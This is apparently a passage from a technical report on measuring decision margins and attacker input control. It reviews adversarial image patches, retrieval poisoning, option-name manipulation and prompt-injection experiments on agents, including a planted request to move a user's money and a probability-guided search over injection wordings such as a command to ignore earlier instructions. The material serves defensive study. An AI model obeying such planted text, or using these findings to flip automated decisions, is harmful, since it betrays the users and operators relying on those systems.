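For an image classifier, the distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest pixel change that flips the answer. An attack that searches for this change gives an upper bound on the distance, because the boundary can be no farther away than any change that flips the answer. An attack with a fixed budget shows only whether it found a flip within that budget, and has to run again at other budgets to locate the boundary.

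DeepFool, an attack from 2016, treats the boundary as flat near the current input and takes the shortest step to it. In the earlier linear example, the margin was 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the complaint was at (1.0, 0.5). The shortest step moves it to (0.88, 0.66), where both terms equal 2.64 and the margin is zero. The step's length of 0.2 is the exact distance to the boundary because this boundary is flat.

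A neural network's decision boundary is usually curved, so DeepFool's first step usually misses it and the method has to take more steps. DeepFool eventually crosses the boundary, but each step is the shortest from the current point, not from the original input, so the crossing can be farther from the input than the nearest point on the boundary.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, reduce this error with MarginAttack, which alternates between a step toward the boundary and a step along it, back toward the original input. They tested it on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with pixel values from 0 to 255. With changes of straight-line length 25, MarginAttack succeeded on 73.9% of images and DeepFool on 52.6%, so DeepFool overstated the distance for at least a fifth of the images.

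The extra accuracy required more time. DeepFool took 21 seconds for a batch of 200 images, and MarginAttack took 51. The Carlini-Wagner attack, whose success rate came within about two percentage points of MarginAttack's, took 100 to 350 seconds depending on its settings.

Even a good attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary. Some networks' gradients give little information about where the boundary is, a problem called gradient masking, and an attack that follows them may miss a boundary close by. Zhang and colleagues start their search from several random points partly for this reason. They also cite evidence that gradient masking can make estimates from sampled slopes too large.

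A certificate, such as one from the Lipschitz bound, gives a lower bound on the margin. If it rules out successful attacks that change each pixel by up to 1, and the best attack found needs changes of 6, an attacker limited to 3 may or may not succeed.

Text has no agreed measure of distance, but the number of additions needed to flip a decision can serve instead. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, flip decisions by adding up to ten outside comments to a record. After each success, their program removes the comments one at a time and leaves out any that the flip doesn't need. The number left is an upper bound on how many comments an attacker needs, since better comments might flip the decision with fewer.

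### When the logit gap can stand in for distance

Running an attack on every incoming case is too slow for most live systems, and exact verification is practical only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked whether the logit gap could rank cases by distance instead. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

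d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) if and only if d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

where d_in is the distance to the boundary and d_out is the gap between the top two logits. In other words, both measures put all inputs in the same order.

They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for detection with a cutoff on the logit gap. If the orders agree, then for any attack budget some cutoff separates the inputs an attacker can flip from the rest. If two inputs are out of order, no cutoff works for a budget just large enough to flip the one closer to the decision boundary. That input's logit gap is at least as large as the farther one's, so any cutoff that catches it also wrongly catches the farther one.

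Real models are only approximately consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.75 means that the measures agree on the order of about 87% of pairs.

They tested 19 models on CIFAR10 and 13 on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. All the models had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. For each of the 10,000 images in each test set, they estimated the distance to the boundary using FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. To check these estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and farther than 8/255 from the boundary with the accuracy left after a standard set of attacks. The two differed by an average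 of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR10 and 0.48 for CIFAR100, so the estimated distances were probably close to the smallest that attacks could find.

The relation was strong for 30 of the 32 models. The two exceptions were CIFAR10 models trained with methods by Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2023). The table shows how well the logit gap detected images whose classification an attacker could change by altering each pixel by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column gives the share of robust images that the detector wrongly flagged when its cutoff was set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

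| Models | Kendall's τ | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other 17 on CIFAR10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| All 13 on CIFAR100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| Xu and colleagues' model | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues' model | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |

The results held up in two further tests. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, τ was between 0.63 and 0.78 for five models. For ten CIFAR10 models trained and tested with straight-line distance, it was between 0.66 and 0.80.

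An input's distance from the decision boundary is roughly its logit gap divided by the model's sensitivity, so the gap should rank inputs by distance well when sensitivity varies little between them. Ngnawé and colleagues similarly suggest that the consistent models preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor, when they turn an image into the internal representation used to compute the logits.

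The two exceptions are harder to explain. Both training methods deliberately enlarge the distance to the boundary, which could disturb its relation to the logits. But a model trained with Ding and colleagues' method still reached 0.66 as one of the ten tested with straight-line distance. General robustness doesn't reliably indicate whether the logit gap works either, since Xu and colleagues' model kept 63.9% accuracy under attack, the third highest among the 19 CIFAR10 models. An operator can't know whether the logit gap works for a particular model without testing it.

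Ngnawé and colleagues partly remedied both exceptions by training a small network that takes the model's internal representation as input and predicts the distance. They trained it on 5,000 images whose distances they had estimated. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. False alarm rates fell to 51% and 33%, still higher than for nearly all the other models.

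As with the doubled linear model, raw logit gaps can't be compared between models. The cutoff that caught 95% of vulnerable images was 1.2 for one CIFAR10 model and 11.0 for another.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to decision models. The study covers image classifiers built with training methods from 2018 to 2023, under attacks that could slightly alter every pixel. An attacker who writes one field of a complaint changes the input very differently. Adversarial training probably matters too, because without it nearly every image may lie so close to the boundary that ranking them by distance is of little use. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's experiment on FinBERT is closer to the complaint router, but it didn't test the logit gap alone.

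### Flips that repeat and flips that don't

To see how many apparent successes could be noise, Wang and colleagues sent records to Jev a second time without any added text. The repeat changed 1.4% of correct decisions overall and 4.4% on MuSR, a set of questions about long stories. They also added a neutral note to test whether extra text alone changes the answer, whatever it says, and this also changed 1.4%.

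They also require a minimum margin on the wrong side of the boundary. For a multiple-choice question, the wrong answer must lead the right one by at least 0.1 in probability. For a yes/no question, the probability must pass 0.5 by at least 0.1. For a score, the result must lie outside the correct interval by at least a tenth of the scale. Their attack flipped 44.9% of Jev's correct decisions when any change counted and 34.7% under this rule. On film reviews that Jev scored from 0 to 4, the rate fell from 43.1% to 19.0%.

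A minimum margin of 0.1 is several times the usual variation between calls, so it should exclude most accidental flips. But it is stricter for yes/no questions than for choices between two named options. A yes/no question requires a probability of 0.60, or log-odds of 0.41, while two named options require only 0.55 against 0.45, or log-odds of 0.20. A minimum set in log-odds would be equally strict for both.

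Repeating a call only once understates how much noise can affect a search. Suppose a case close to the boundary flips by chance in 1 call out of 100. Over 64 independent calls, the probability of at least one flip is 0.47, and a search that stops at the first flip would record it as a success. Resending the successful inputs after the search helps identify such false successes. Wang and colleagues sent each successful input five more times, and 72 of 75 flipped the decision every time. For 71 of the 75, Jev also answered the original record correctly in at least four of five calls, so very few of these successes can be due to noise.

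### Clean margins and margins under attack

Wu and Lim measure the margin as the average probability of the safe actions minus that of the attacker's target. Unlike the clean margin, theirs is measured with the original attack text already in the input. In one case it was −0.73 because that text had succeeded before any optimisation.

A margin measured under attack should predict the success of further attacks better than a clean margin does, because it already includes part of the shift. Suppose two complaints have clean margins of 2.0, and the same added sentence lowers the first to 0.3 and the second to 1.9. The first is easier to flip with a slightly stronger attack, even though the clean margins are equal. But measuring a margin this way requires running an attack, so results based on such margins don't show how well an operator could forecast attacks from clean cases.

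In a live system, the operator may not have a clean margin. If the router favors the mortgage team by a wide margin, the customer may have added a sentence to the complaint to produce that result. Rerunning the model without the customer's text would help if the record contained other evidence, but the router has little evidence besides the complaint. Operators should therefore measure clean margins on trusted test cases and assume that an attacker may already have changed the margin of an incoming case.

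### Measurement procedures

For a hosted model:

1. Fix the model version, the question and the order of the menu. Send each trusted test case at least five times and keep the cases that the model usually answers correctly.
2. Average each option's probability over the calls, then compute the log-odds of the leading answer over the runner-up and over any answer an attacker might want.
3. Work out the range that rounding allows. For a rival at 0.00, record a lower limit.
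4. Send the cases again, once unchanged and once with a neutral sentence where an outsider could write. Note how far the margins move.
5. When testing an attack, count a flip only if the wrong answer leads by more than this movement in most of several fresh calls.

For a model with available weights:

1. Read the logits at full precision in the order the operator uses, and repeat with the menu reordered to see how much of the gap depends on the layout.
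2. Choose a random sample of cases and search for the smallest change that flips each one, altering only what an outsider could write. Ngnawé and colleagues found 500 images enough to estimate accuracy under attack on the full test set for the consistent models.
3. Compare the order of the logit gaps with the order of the smallest changes. If they agree closely, use the gap to rank the remaining cases and take its cutoff from the sample.
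4. If they disagree, train a predictor of distance on the sample or attack the important cases individually. Add a certificate where a decision needs a guaranteed lower bound.

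## Measuring how much of the input the attacker controls

The flip condition compares the margin with the attainable shift, S. Models do not output S, so studies describe the attacker's input control instead. Input control covers which field the attacker can write in, how much of the input the attacker's text makes up, which edits the attacker can make, and whether the operator tells the model who wrote each part.

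Suppose the bank's record contains a complaint, an account history and notes from staff. The customer writes only the complaint. They can write anything when they file it, but later they may only be able to add a reply. The bank may mark the complaint as the customer's words, or it may merge everything into one block of text.

### Fields, edits and labels

Attacks on decision models differ in all of these respects.

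| Attack | Where the attacker writes | Allowed edits | Marked as outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | one slot in a tool result | replace the slot's text | no |
| Birur and colleagues | one field of the record | append | no |
| JevOut | inside the record | insert sentences | no |
| Wang and colleagues | after the record | add up to 10 comments of 400 characters | yes |

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels of access. At the lower level, the attacker writes part of the material being judged, such as a support ticket. At the higher level, the attacker also writes text inside the question, such as the descriptions of the options. Most outsiders, like the bank's customer, have only lower-level access.

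Which input field is most vulnerable to injection depends on the model. *DecisionRobust* placed the same four injection templates either after the material under judgement or after the question's instructions. On Jev and three other models, the templates changed more decisions when they followed the material. On OpenJEV and Liquid D1, they changed more when they followed the instructions.

The kinds of edit an attacker can make can matter more than the field. Hu and colleagues tried twelve kinds of edit on Jev and counted only edits that left the right answer unchanged. Among decisions Jev got right on the original input, paraphrasing a sentence flipped 8.0% and swapping words for synonyms flipped 9.1%. Adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2%, and adding a command flipped 92.0%. An attacker who can add text is evidently much stronger than one who can only reword existing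 text. The number of queries doesn't explain this gap, since the synonym attack could use 256 per question and the argument and command attacks only 96.

Appending text leaves the trusted text intact, but inserting text can separate a fact from the sentence that qualifies it, and replacing text can remove evidence. The more an edit disturbs the original evidence, the harder it is to be sure that the correct answer hasn't changed.

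Labelling outside text doesn't by itself stop it from influencing the decision. Wang and colleagues numbered each comment and marked it as external, but the comments still flipped about a third of Jev's correct decisions. JevOut's unmarked sentences flipped 56.6% of correct decisions on nearly the same cases, but this doesn't show that the missing label made the difference, because JevOut is also allowed to add new facts, and 99 of its 125 successes did. When only successes that passed a check for new facts and other violations count, the marked comments succeeded on 30.1% of cases and JevOut on 10.9%. Wu and Lim left trust labels out of their inputs because the labels would have revealed which text the benchmark treats as hostile.

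### The attacker-control fraction

The attacker-control fraction measures the attacker's share of the text:

attacker-control fraction = attacker-written characters / all characters in the observation

The observation is the material the model reads about the case, and the measure is the fraction of its characters that the attacker wrote. If a 2,000-character record includes a 300-character comment from the attacker, the fraction is 300/2,000, or 0.15. If a record of the same length consists of the attacker's 1,850-character complaint and a few account details, the fraction is 0.925. Wu and Lim use this measure and report cases between 0.848 and 0.913, in which the tool result was little more than the attacker's snippet.

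The fraction depends on what counts as the observation. Wu and Lim count only the latest tool result, excluding the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the menu. If the bank's question and option definitions add another 3,000 characters, the customer with the 1,850-character complaint has written 0.37 of everything the model receives. Fractions from two studies are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

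An attacker who appends text also makes the record longer, so adding 300 characters to a 2,000-character record gives the attacker control of 300/2,300 of the input, or 0.13. The ten comments that Wang and colleagues allow could add 4,000 characters to the same record, which would raise the fraction to 0.67. Since the attacker decides how much text to add, an operator should calculate the fraction for the longest text that the form accepts.

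The text an attacker changed may also be much shorter than the text they could have written. In Birur and colleagues' complaint tasks, the customer wrote the whole field, but the attack only adds text to the end. Counting the added text describes the attack the researchers tested, but counting the whole field is probably more relevant to the bank, because a dishonest customer could manipulate all of it from the start.

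Finally, only text that reaches the model should count. Laya, an open decision model that Wang and colleagues tested, reads at most 512 tokens. A comment at the end has no effect if a long record already fills that limit, but a comment at the start can push trusted evidence past it.

### What a character count misses

Moving text can change a decision without altering the fraction. Hu and colleagues reordered the pieces of evidence in questions that require several steps of reasoning, without adding any words, and this flipped 72.0% of Jev's correct decisions. The rate is imprecise because only 25 questions were eligible for this test.

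The content of the text matters too, so a character count would miss differences in control between notes of equal length. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the neutral note had no more effect than repeating the query, but a note with an observer's opinion in favour of a wrong answer changed 17.1% of Jev's correct decisions. On MuSR, the neutral note changed 2.9% and the opinion 50.0%.

A count also ignores whether the trusted text contradicts the attacker. If a staff note states that the bank sold the debt to a collector, a customer who argues for the mortgage team has to overcome that note. If the rest of the record is only an account number and a date, nothing in it contradicts the customer.

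Wang and colleagues' results by dataset fit this explanation. Counting only successes that passed the check, their comments flipped 59.7% of correct decisions on MuSR and 17.6% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The comments succeeded more often on MuSR even though they probably made up a smaller share of the input there, since MuSR's stories are longer. A BoolQ passage usually makes the answer clear, while a MuSR story is more open to interpretation.

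### Pixels and patches

For images, the usual measures are the number of pixels the attacker may change and the area of a patch they may place. An attacker who can change any 100 pixels has more freedom than one with a 10 × 10 patch, because they can choose the most influential pixels anywhere in the image.

Attacks generally succeed more often with larger patches. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested square patches from 8 × 8 to 128 × 128 pixels on ResNet, an image classifier. The success rate rose with each increase in size and was close to 100% from 64 × 64 upward. If the images were 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, a 64 × 64 patch would cover about 8% of the area.

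Attack success can rise abruptly as the attacker controls more of the input. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a patch to attack OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The attacker had access to the model's weights. Success was modest when the patch covered up to 1% of the image, but reached 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. Results across three random seeds varied most when the patch covered between 2% and 3%.

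The flip condition would produce a similar curve if many decisions had similar margins, because a small increase in the attainable shift would then push it past most of those margins at once. A robot also makes many decisions in each task, so small errors can accumulate and may make the curve steeper than it would be for a single decision.

*TAPDreamer* (2026) separates the effect of a patch's area from that of its content and position. In simulation, a robot attempted 40 tasks 50 times each. Enlarging an optimised patch from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image cut the robot's success rate from 65.60% to 3.85%. Random patches of the same sizes had little effect, with success rates of 90.80% and 89.25%, so the optimised patch did more than hide part of the scene.

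Position mattered just as much. When the researchers optimised separate patches of equal area for each corner of the image, the robot failed every time. When they moved the upper-left patch to the other corners without changing it, the robot succeeded in 93.50% to 95.00% of attempts.

A good position can partly make up for a small patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tried two patches at positions throughout each correctly classified image and counted a success if any position caused an error. A 10 × 10 patch succeeded on 69% or 71% of images, depending on the patch. A 50 × 50 patch, with 25 times the area, succeeded on 84% or 94%. These rates assume the attacker can test every position, and an attacker who has to place a patch without testing would succeed less often.

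Larger patches don't always make attacks more successful. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied patch size in four steps on 331 images, and success generally rose with size, but not at every step. Patch area therefore only roughly measures the attacker's control, and only when position and content are comparable.

### Columns in a table

A model that reads tabular data, such as a loan application, receives a fixed set of columns. The applicant can change some, such as the stated purpose of the loan, but not others, such as their repayment history. The simplest measure of control is the number of columns they can change.

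As in the linear example, it also matters how much each column can move the decision. Suppose the clean margin is 1.5 in log-odds and the applicant could lower it by 1.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 through four different columns. If the effects add up, an applicant who controls the first two columns can lower the margin by 1.7 and flip the decision. An applicant who controls the last three can lower it by only 0.8 and fails, despite controlling more columns.

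Columns can also depend on each other. The monthly payment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an applicant who changes the term must also change the payment, or the bank will notice the mismatch. This can reduce the attainable shift, because the change in one column may reduce the benefit of changing the other. Operators should therefore count the combinations of values that an applicant could plausibly submit and treat columns that have to change together as one.

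### Planted passages

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model. An attacker who can add documents to the collection controls part of the model's input. These systems usually produce free text, but researchers can still check whether the answer is the one the attacker chose.

*Divide and Doubt* (2026) distinguishes the number of passages an attacker may plant for each question from the number the system retrieves. If the attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves them all, they make up the whole input at a retrieval depth of 5 but a quarter of it at a depth of 20. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) argues that the additional clean passages may dilute or override the planted ones, but it bases this on reasoning,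 not on a measured fall in attack success.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) reports the closest equivalent of the attacker-control fraction, which is the average share of retrieved documents that the attacker planted. This share includes documents planted for other questions, so it can overstate how much of the input supports the attacker's answer to a particular question.

Planting more passages usually makes an attack more successful, but the first passage often accounts for most of the success. On a set of biomedical questions, *MIRAGE* (2025) raised the number of planted documents from one to five while the system always retrieved five. Success rose from 78.34% to 90.20% for attacks aimed at single facts and from 46.77% to 53.90% for attacks aimed at whole documents.

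These gains are much smaller than they would be if each document succeeded or failed independently. If each had a 78.34% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 99.95% of the time. If each had a 46.77% chance, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time, but the measured rate was 53.90%. All five documents evidently tend to fail on the same questions, perhaps because the model strongly favors the right answer or the genuine evidence is clear.

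*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested whether one planted passage is enough for an attack to succeed. With five planted passages, the system gave the attacker's answer to 92 questions. When the researchers tested each planted passage without the other four, at least one was enough for 91 of those questions. More control can add little when an attack already succeeds with so little. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports success above 91% on two question sets with a single pair of planted documents, and more documents helped mainly on a third, harder set.

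Planting more passages can also raise an attack's success when the model already receives the attacker's text. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a preregistered study of attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The system retrieved the planted text every time, even when there was only one passage for a question. Success still increased with more passages, reaching 33 of 150 questions (22%) with five. Retrieval alone did not ensure success, and the additional passages gave the attacker more weight against the official text.

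### The answer menu as an input

A decision model's input also includes the menu of answers it can choose from. Each option usually has a short name, such as "billing", and a definition that states when it applies. The attacker-control fraction doesn't count the menu, but changing a few characters in it can change many decisions.

In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the names of options or their definitions. Their main test used 1,200 two-option questions, such as whether a person should inspect an AI agent's work. Normally "yes" is defined to mean that inspection is needed and "no" that it isn't. The researchers swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should then return the other name, so they counted a flip whenever the model chose a different definition than before the swap.

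The table shows flip rates for five of the name pairs tested. Open-Jev's rates come from a larger set of 1,800 questions.

| Option names | Laya | Jev | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| false / true | 49.7% | 31.9% | 47.8% |
| negative / positive | 48.3% | 4.2% | 23.4% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 1.7% | 26.0% |

For Laya and Jev, the meaning of the names clearly matters, because the same swap had little effect with 0/1 or A/B. Repeating identical requests changed at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions, so noise can't explain its 32.5% flip rate. Open-Jev's results are harder to interpret because it flipped more often with A/B than with yes/no, and its accuracy was low even before the swap.

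With yes/no names, the swap also lowered Laya's AUC from 93.8% to 23.2%. Laya now mostly ranked the two kinds of cases in the wrong order, so an operator couldn't have fixed the decisions by moving the threshold.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found that open models' sensitivity to option names comes from how the software writes each option into the input. Laya's software writes the name followed by the definition, and removing the names eliminated the sensitivity. Another open model, VON, receives only the definition, and changing the names had no effect on it. Adding names to VON's input reduced its accuracy from 0.85 to 0.23 on cases where the names contradicted the definitions. The researchers changed no weights in either model. Jev's internals are closed, so its sensitivity may have a different cause.

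The evidence for neutral names as a remedy is mixed. Azizi and colleagues found that renaming options to A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on a routing test whose rules appeared only in the definitions. Sun and colleagues found that letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% on 683 questions with three to sixteen options. An operator can check a setup by asking the same question twice with the same definitions but different names. If the probabilities differ by more than the usual variation between calls, the names are influencing the decision.

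Only staff who configure the bank's router can edit the team names, so a customer would have to break into the bank's systems to change them. Outsiders have more influence when software builds the menu from material they supply, such as sellers' product titles or outside developers' tools. Wu and Lim cite studies in which attackers changed the names and descriptions of tools to make an AI agent choose them. Researchers have also attacked agent guardrails through option names.

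Controlling the options doesn't always give an attacker more influence than controlling the material being judged. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Jev, a command added to the text of a wrong option flipped 21.1% of correct decisions, while a command in the material being judged flipped 92.0%. Adding wrong options that closely resembled the right one flipped 8.3%, and reordering the options flipped 2.4%. But the same near-miss options flipped 83.9% of correct decisions on jevhome-E, a model that compares the input with each option by similarity. An operator who lets outsiders supply options should therefore test control of the options separately from control of the material being judged.

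## An experiment that measured both margin and control

Wu and Lim recorded a margin and an attacker-control fraction for each of 510 attacks on Jev, so their study tests fairly directly whether the two predict success. Their strongest attack succeeded in 18 cases. The margin was small in 13 of these, and in four of the other five the attacker had written most of the material Jev was judging. This is roughly what the flip condition implies. But nine of the 18 attacks had already worked before Wu and Lim searched for better wording, and every success involved either one particular attacker goal or one particular user request. The study therefore supports the prediction less firmly than its main table suggests.

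### Agent attacks rebuilt as decisions

The cases come from the benchmark in *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI agents built on chat models. In each case, a user asks the agent to fetch something, and an attacker has planted a request in the fetched material. For example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one "review" is a request to move money out of the user's account. Wu and Lim took the 30 attacker goals that would harm the user directly, such as making a payment or unlocking a door. They combined each goal with 17 contexts, each consisting of a user request and the tool that answers it, for a total of 30 × 17 = 510 cases.

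Wu and Lim stop each case just after the planted text arrives and ask Jev 1.13.0 to choose the agent's next action. Jev reads the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, and the attacker can write in only one slot of the tool result. In the main version, Jev may only give the user a final answer, call the same tool again, or call the tool the attacker wants. The final answer is the safe action. Jev chose it in all 510 cases when there was no attack, so every case is clean-correct.

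An attack succeeds if Jev chooses the attacker's tool. A successful attack would not always cause harm. For example, a bank transfer might fail if the agent hadn't looked up the account first. The four experiments used 54,060 calls in total.

### Fixed attacks and the effect of wording

Wu and Lim began with the benchmark's original attack text, sent once per case. Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%), and the average probability of that action rose by 0.043. Jev's answer changed in 17 cases in total. In the other eight, it switched to calling the same tool again, which did not help the attacker. With a longer menu of eight actions, Jev chose the attacker's action in 8 cases instead of 9.

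The benchmark also contains a reinforced version of each attack, which begins with an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. This version was weaker against Jev, succeeding in none of the 510 cases and raising the target's average probability by only 0.009. The same wording usually strengthens attacks on agents built on chat models. Zhan and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-4 carried out 14.7% of direct-harm requests without it and 33.3% with it. Of the 20 agents in their main comparison, only one, built on Claude-2, became harder to attack. They suggest that such wording can also alert a model to the attack. Something similar may happen in Jev, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

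To find out which words were responsible, Wu and Lim sent each case in five different wordings. The last column of the table compares the target's average probability with its probability without an attack.

| Wording of the planted request | Calls that chose the attacker's action, of 2,550 | Cases with at least 3 such calls in 5 | Rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 51 | 11 | 0.043 |
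| marked as important | 56 | 11 | 0.037 |
| with a command to ignore earlier instructions | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| with both additions | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| rewritten in a conversational tone | 34 | 7 | 0.037 |

The command to ignore earlier instructions caused nearly all of the drop in the attack's effectiveness. Wu and Lim had expected the conversational version to work as well as the original, but it did slightly worse. These results are averages; most cases barely changed, and a minority changed considerably.

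The command makes the attacker's text longer, which raises the attacker-control fraction, but it reduced the shift so much that no attack succeeded. Whether controlling a larger share of the characters helps the attacker evidently depends on which characters are added.

The next experiment tested whether Jev gives more weight to planted text that claims to be relevant. Wu and Lim put a line before the attacker's request that described it as related, or directly related, to the surrounding material. They compared both versions with a neutral line, to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of adding words. The claim of direct relevance raised the target's probability by 0.003, and the milder claim lowered it by 0.0025. Both effects were below 0.02, the threshold Wu and Lim had set in advance for an effect large enough to matter in practice. Still, the stronger claim had the larger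 effect for all 30 attacker goals.

### A search guided by Jev's probabilities

In the last experiment, the attacker had score feedback. For each case, a program started with the original attack and tried 24 variations from a fixed set of 72. The variations differed in the words around the attacker's request and in how often the request appeared. The program kept a variation only if it raised the target's reported probability by at least 0.01.

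At four points in the search, Wu and Lim tested the best text found so far against their rule of at least three successes in five fresh calls.

| Rounds of search | Average of the best target probability found | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 9 of 510 |
| 8 | 0.077 | 17 of 510 |
| 16 | 0.083 | 18 of 510 |
| 24 | 0.084 | 18 of 510 |

The search doubled the average probability of the attacker's target action, from about 0.04 to 0.08, but flipped only nine more decisions. In most cases, the target action was still far less likely than the safe one. Nearly all the gains came within the first eight rounds, so more rounds of the same search would probably have added little.

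The program's own scores show that the search raised the target's probability by 0.041 on average, but the fresh calls show a rise of 0.035. The program tends to keep texts that happened to score well in a single call, so part of the measured rise disappears when the calls are repeated. In one case, the attack succeeded in all five calls after 16 rounds but in only two of five after 24.

### Margin and control among the 18 successes

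Wu and Lim then looked for features that set the 18 successful cases apart. One was the initial margin, in probability, which they measured before the search with the original attack text in place:

M₀ = P₀(safe) − P₀(target)

where P₀ is the average over five calls. The other was the attacker-control fraction of the tool result, also from before the search. The search could lengthen the attacker's text, so the fraction may understate how much of the tool result the attacker wrote in the end. If a 400-character tool result contains a 100-character request and the search makes the request appear three times, the attacker's share rises from 0.25 to 300/600, or 0.5.

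The main table groups the cases by whether M₀ was at most 0.1 and by whether the attacker's text made up most of the tool result or was embedded in a longer one. Each cell shows the successes after 24 rounds.

| Initial margin | Attacker's text embedded | Attacker's text most of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| more than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

Attacks flipped all 13 cases with a small margin. Among cases with a larger margin, they succeeded 13.8% of the time when the attacker's text dominated the result and 0.2% of the time when it was embedded. The four large-margin successes in the right-hand column had margins between 0.118 and 0.472.

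Margins of that size are easier to close than they look, because moving probability from the safe action to the target shrinks the margin by twice the amount moved. If the target gains 0.24 and the safe action loses 0.24, a margin of 0.47 disappears. In the five successful cases where the attacker's text dominated, the search raised the target's probability by up to 0.38, which fits the idea that greater control allows a larger shift.

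Wu and Lim also report how well each quantity ranks successes above failures, using the same AUC measure as the FinBERT test. A tie between a success and a failure counts as half.

| Cases compared | Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| embedded text only | small initial margin | 1.00 |
| all, except one attacker goal | attacker's text makes up most of the result | 0.97 |
| all, except one attacker goal | control fraction | 0.98 |

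The excluded goal, "emergency dispatch", accounts for 14 of the 18 successes. Without it, four successes and 489 failures remain. The attacker's text dominated in all four successes and in 25 of the failures, so each success ranks above 464 failures and ties with 25. Counting each tie as half, (464 + 12.5)/489 gives the 0.97.

A high AUC is easier to get than it might seem when there are only four successes. An AUC of 0.97 can also come with many false alarms. An operator who flagged every case in which the attacker's text dominated would flag 29 cases to catch four.

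### A recount without the earlier successes

Nine of the 18 cases had flipped before the search began. When Jev already prefers the attacker's action, M₀ is negative or very close to zero, because it is measured on that same attacked input. The search then starts from a text that already works and replaces it only with one that scores better. These nine cases therefore have small margins and end as successes almost by definition.

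Wu and Lim's appendix gives enough detail to remove them. Our recount below starts from the 501 cases that had not flipped before the search.

When the attacker's text dominated, the one small-margin success was an earlier one, since Jev had already chosen the attacker's action in all five initial calls. The four successes with larger margins were new. That leaves eight earlier successes and five new ones among the 13 embedded successes. We count the embedded success with an initial margin of 0.24 as new, because a case that had already flipped is very unlikely to have a margin that large.

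| Initial margin | Attacker's text embedded | Attacker's text most of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 4 of 4 | no cases |
| more than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The evidence that a small margin leads to success shrinks from 13 cases to four. All four succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, even if the cases are independent, and they all share the same attacker goal. No remaining case combines a small margin with dominant attacker text, so the experiment can't show whether the two together are worse than either alone.

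The ranking of cases by margin is more robust than the table. Wu and Lim report that the 16 smallest margins all belong to successes and that the 33 smallest include all 18 successes. After removing the nine earlier successes, the seven smallest margins still all belong to successes, and all nine new successes are among the 24 smallest of 501. These figures imply that the AUC of the initial margin for new successes is at least 0.99, which is at least as high as the values Wu and Lim report for control. They don't report an AUC for the margin over all cases.

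The margin still predicts success well when emergency dispatch is excluded. Two of the four remaining successes had margins of 0.118 and 0.208, smaller than that of any failed case. For each of the other two, at most 15 failed cases can have had smaller margins. The AUC is therefore at least 0.98, about the same as for the control fraction. On these data, there is little reason to think that an operator needs one quantity for emergency dispatch and a different one for the other goals.

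### The choice of cut-off

Wu and Lim describe the grouping as exploratory, meaning that they didn't fix it before they saw the results. The cut-off of 0.1 affects what the table appears to show about control. The three successes just above it had margins of 0.118, 0.208 and 0.24, and no failed case had a smaller margin than these. If the cut-off had been 0.24, the table of new successes would look like this:

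| Initial margin | Attacker's text embedded | Attacker's text most of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 or less | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| more than 0.24 | 0 of 467 | 2 of 27 |

With this cut-off, the margin explains seven of the nine new successes, leaving only two for control to explain. We chose 0.24 because it separates the cases well, so the second table is no more trustworthy than the first. But comparing the tables shows that half of the evidence for a separate effect of control depends on the choice of cut-off. Using the exact margin for each case would avoid this problem.

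### One goal and one context

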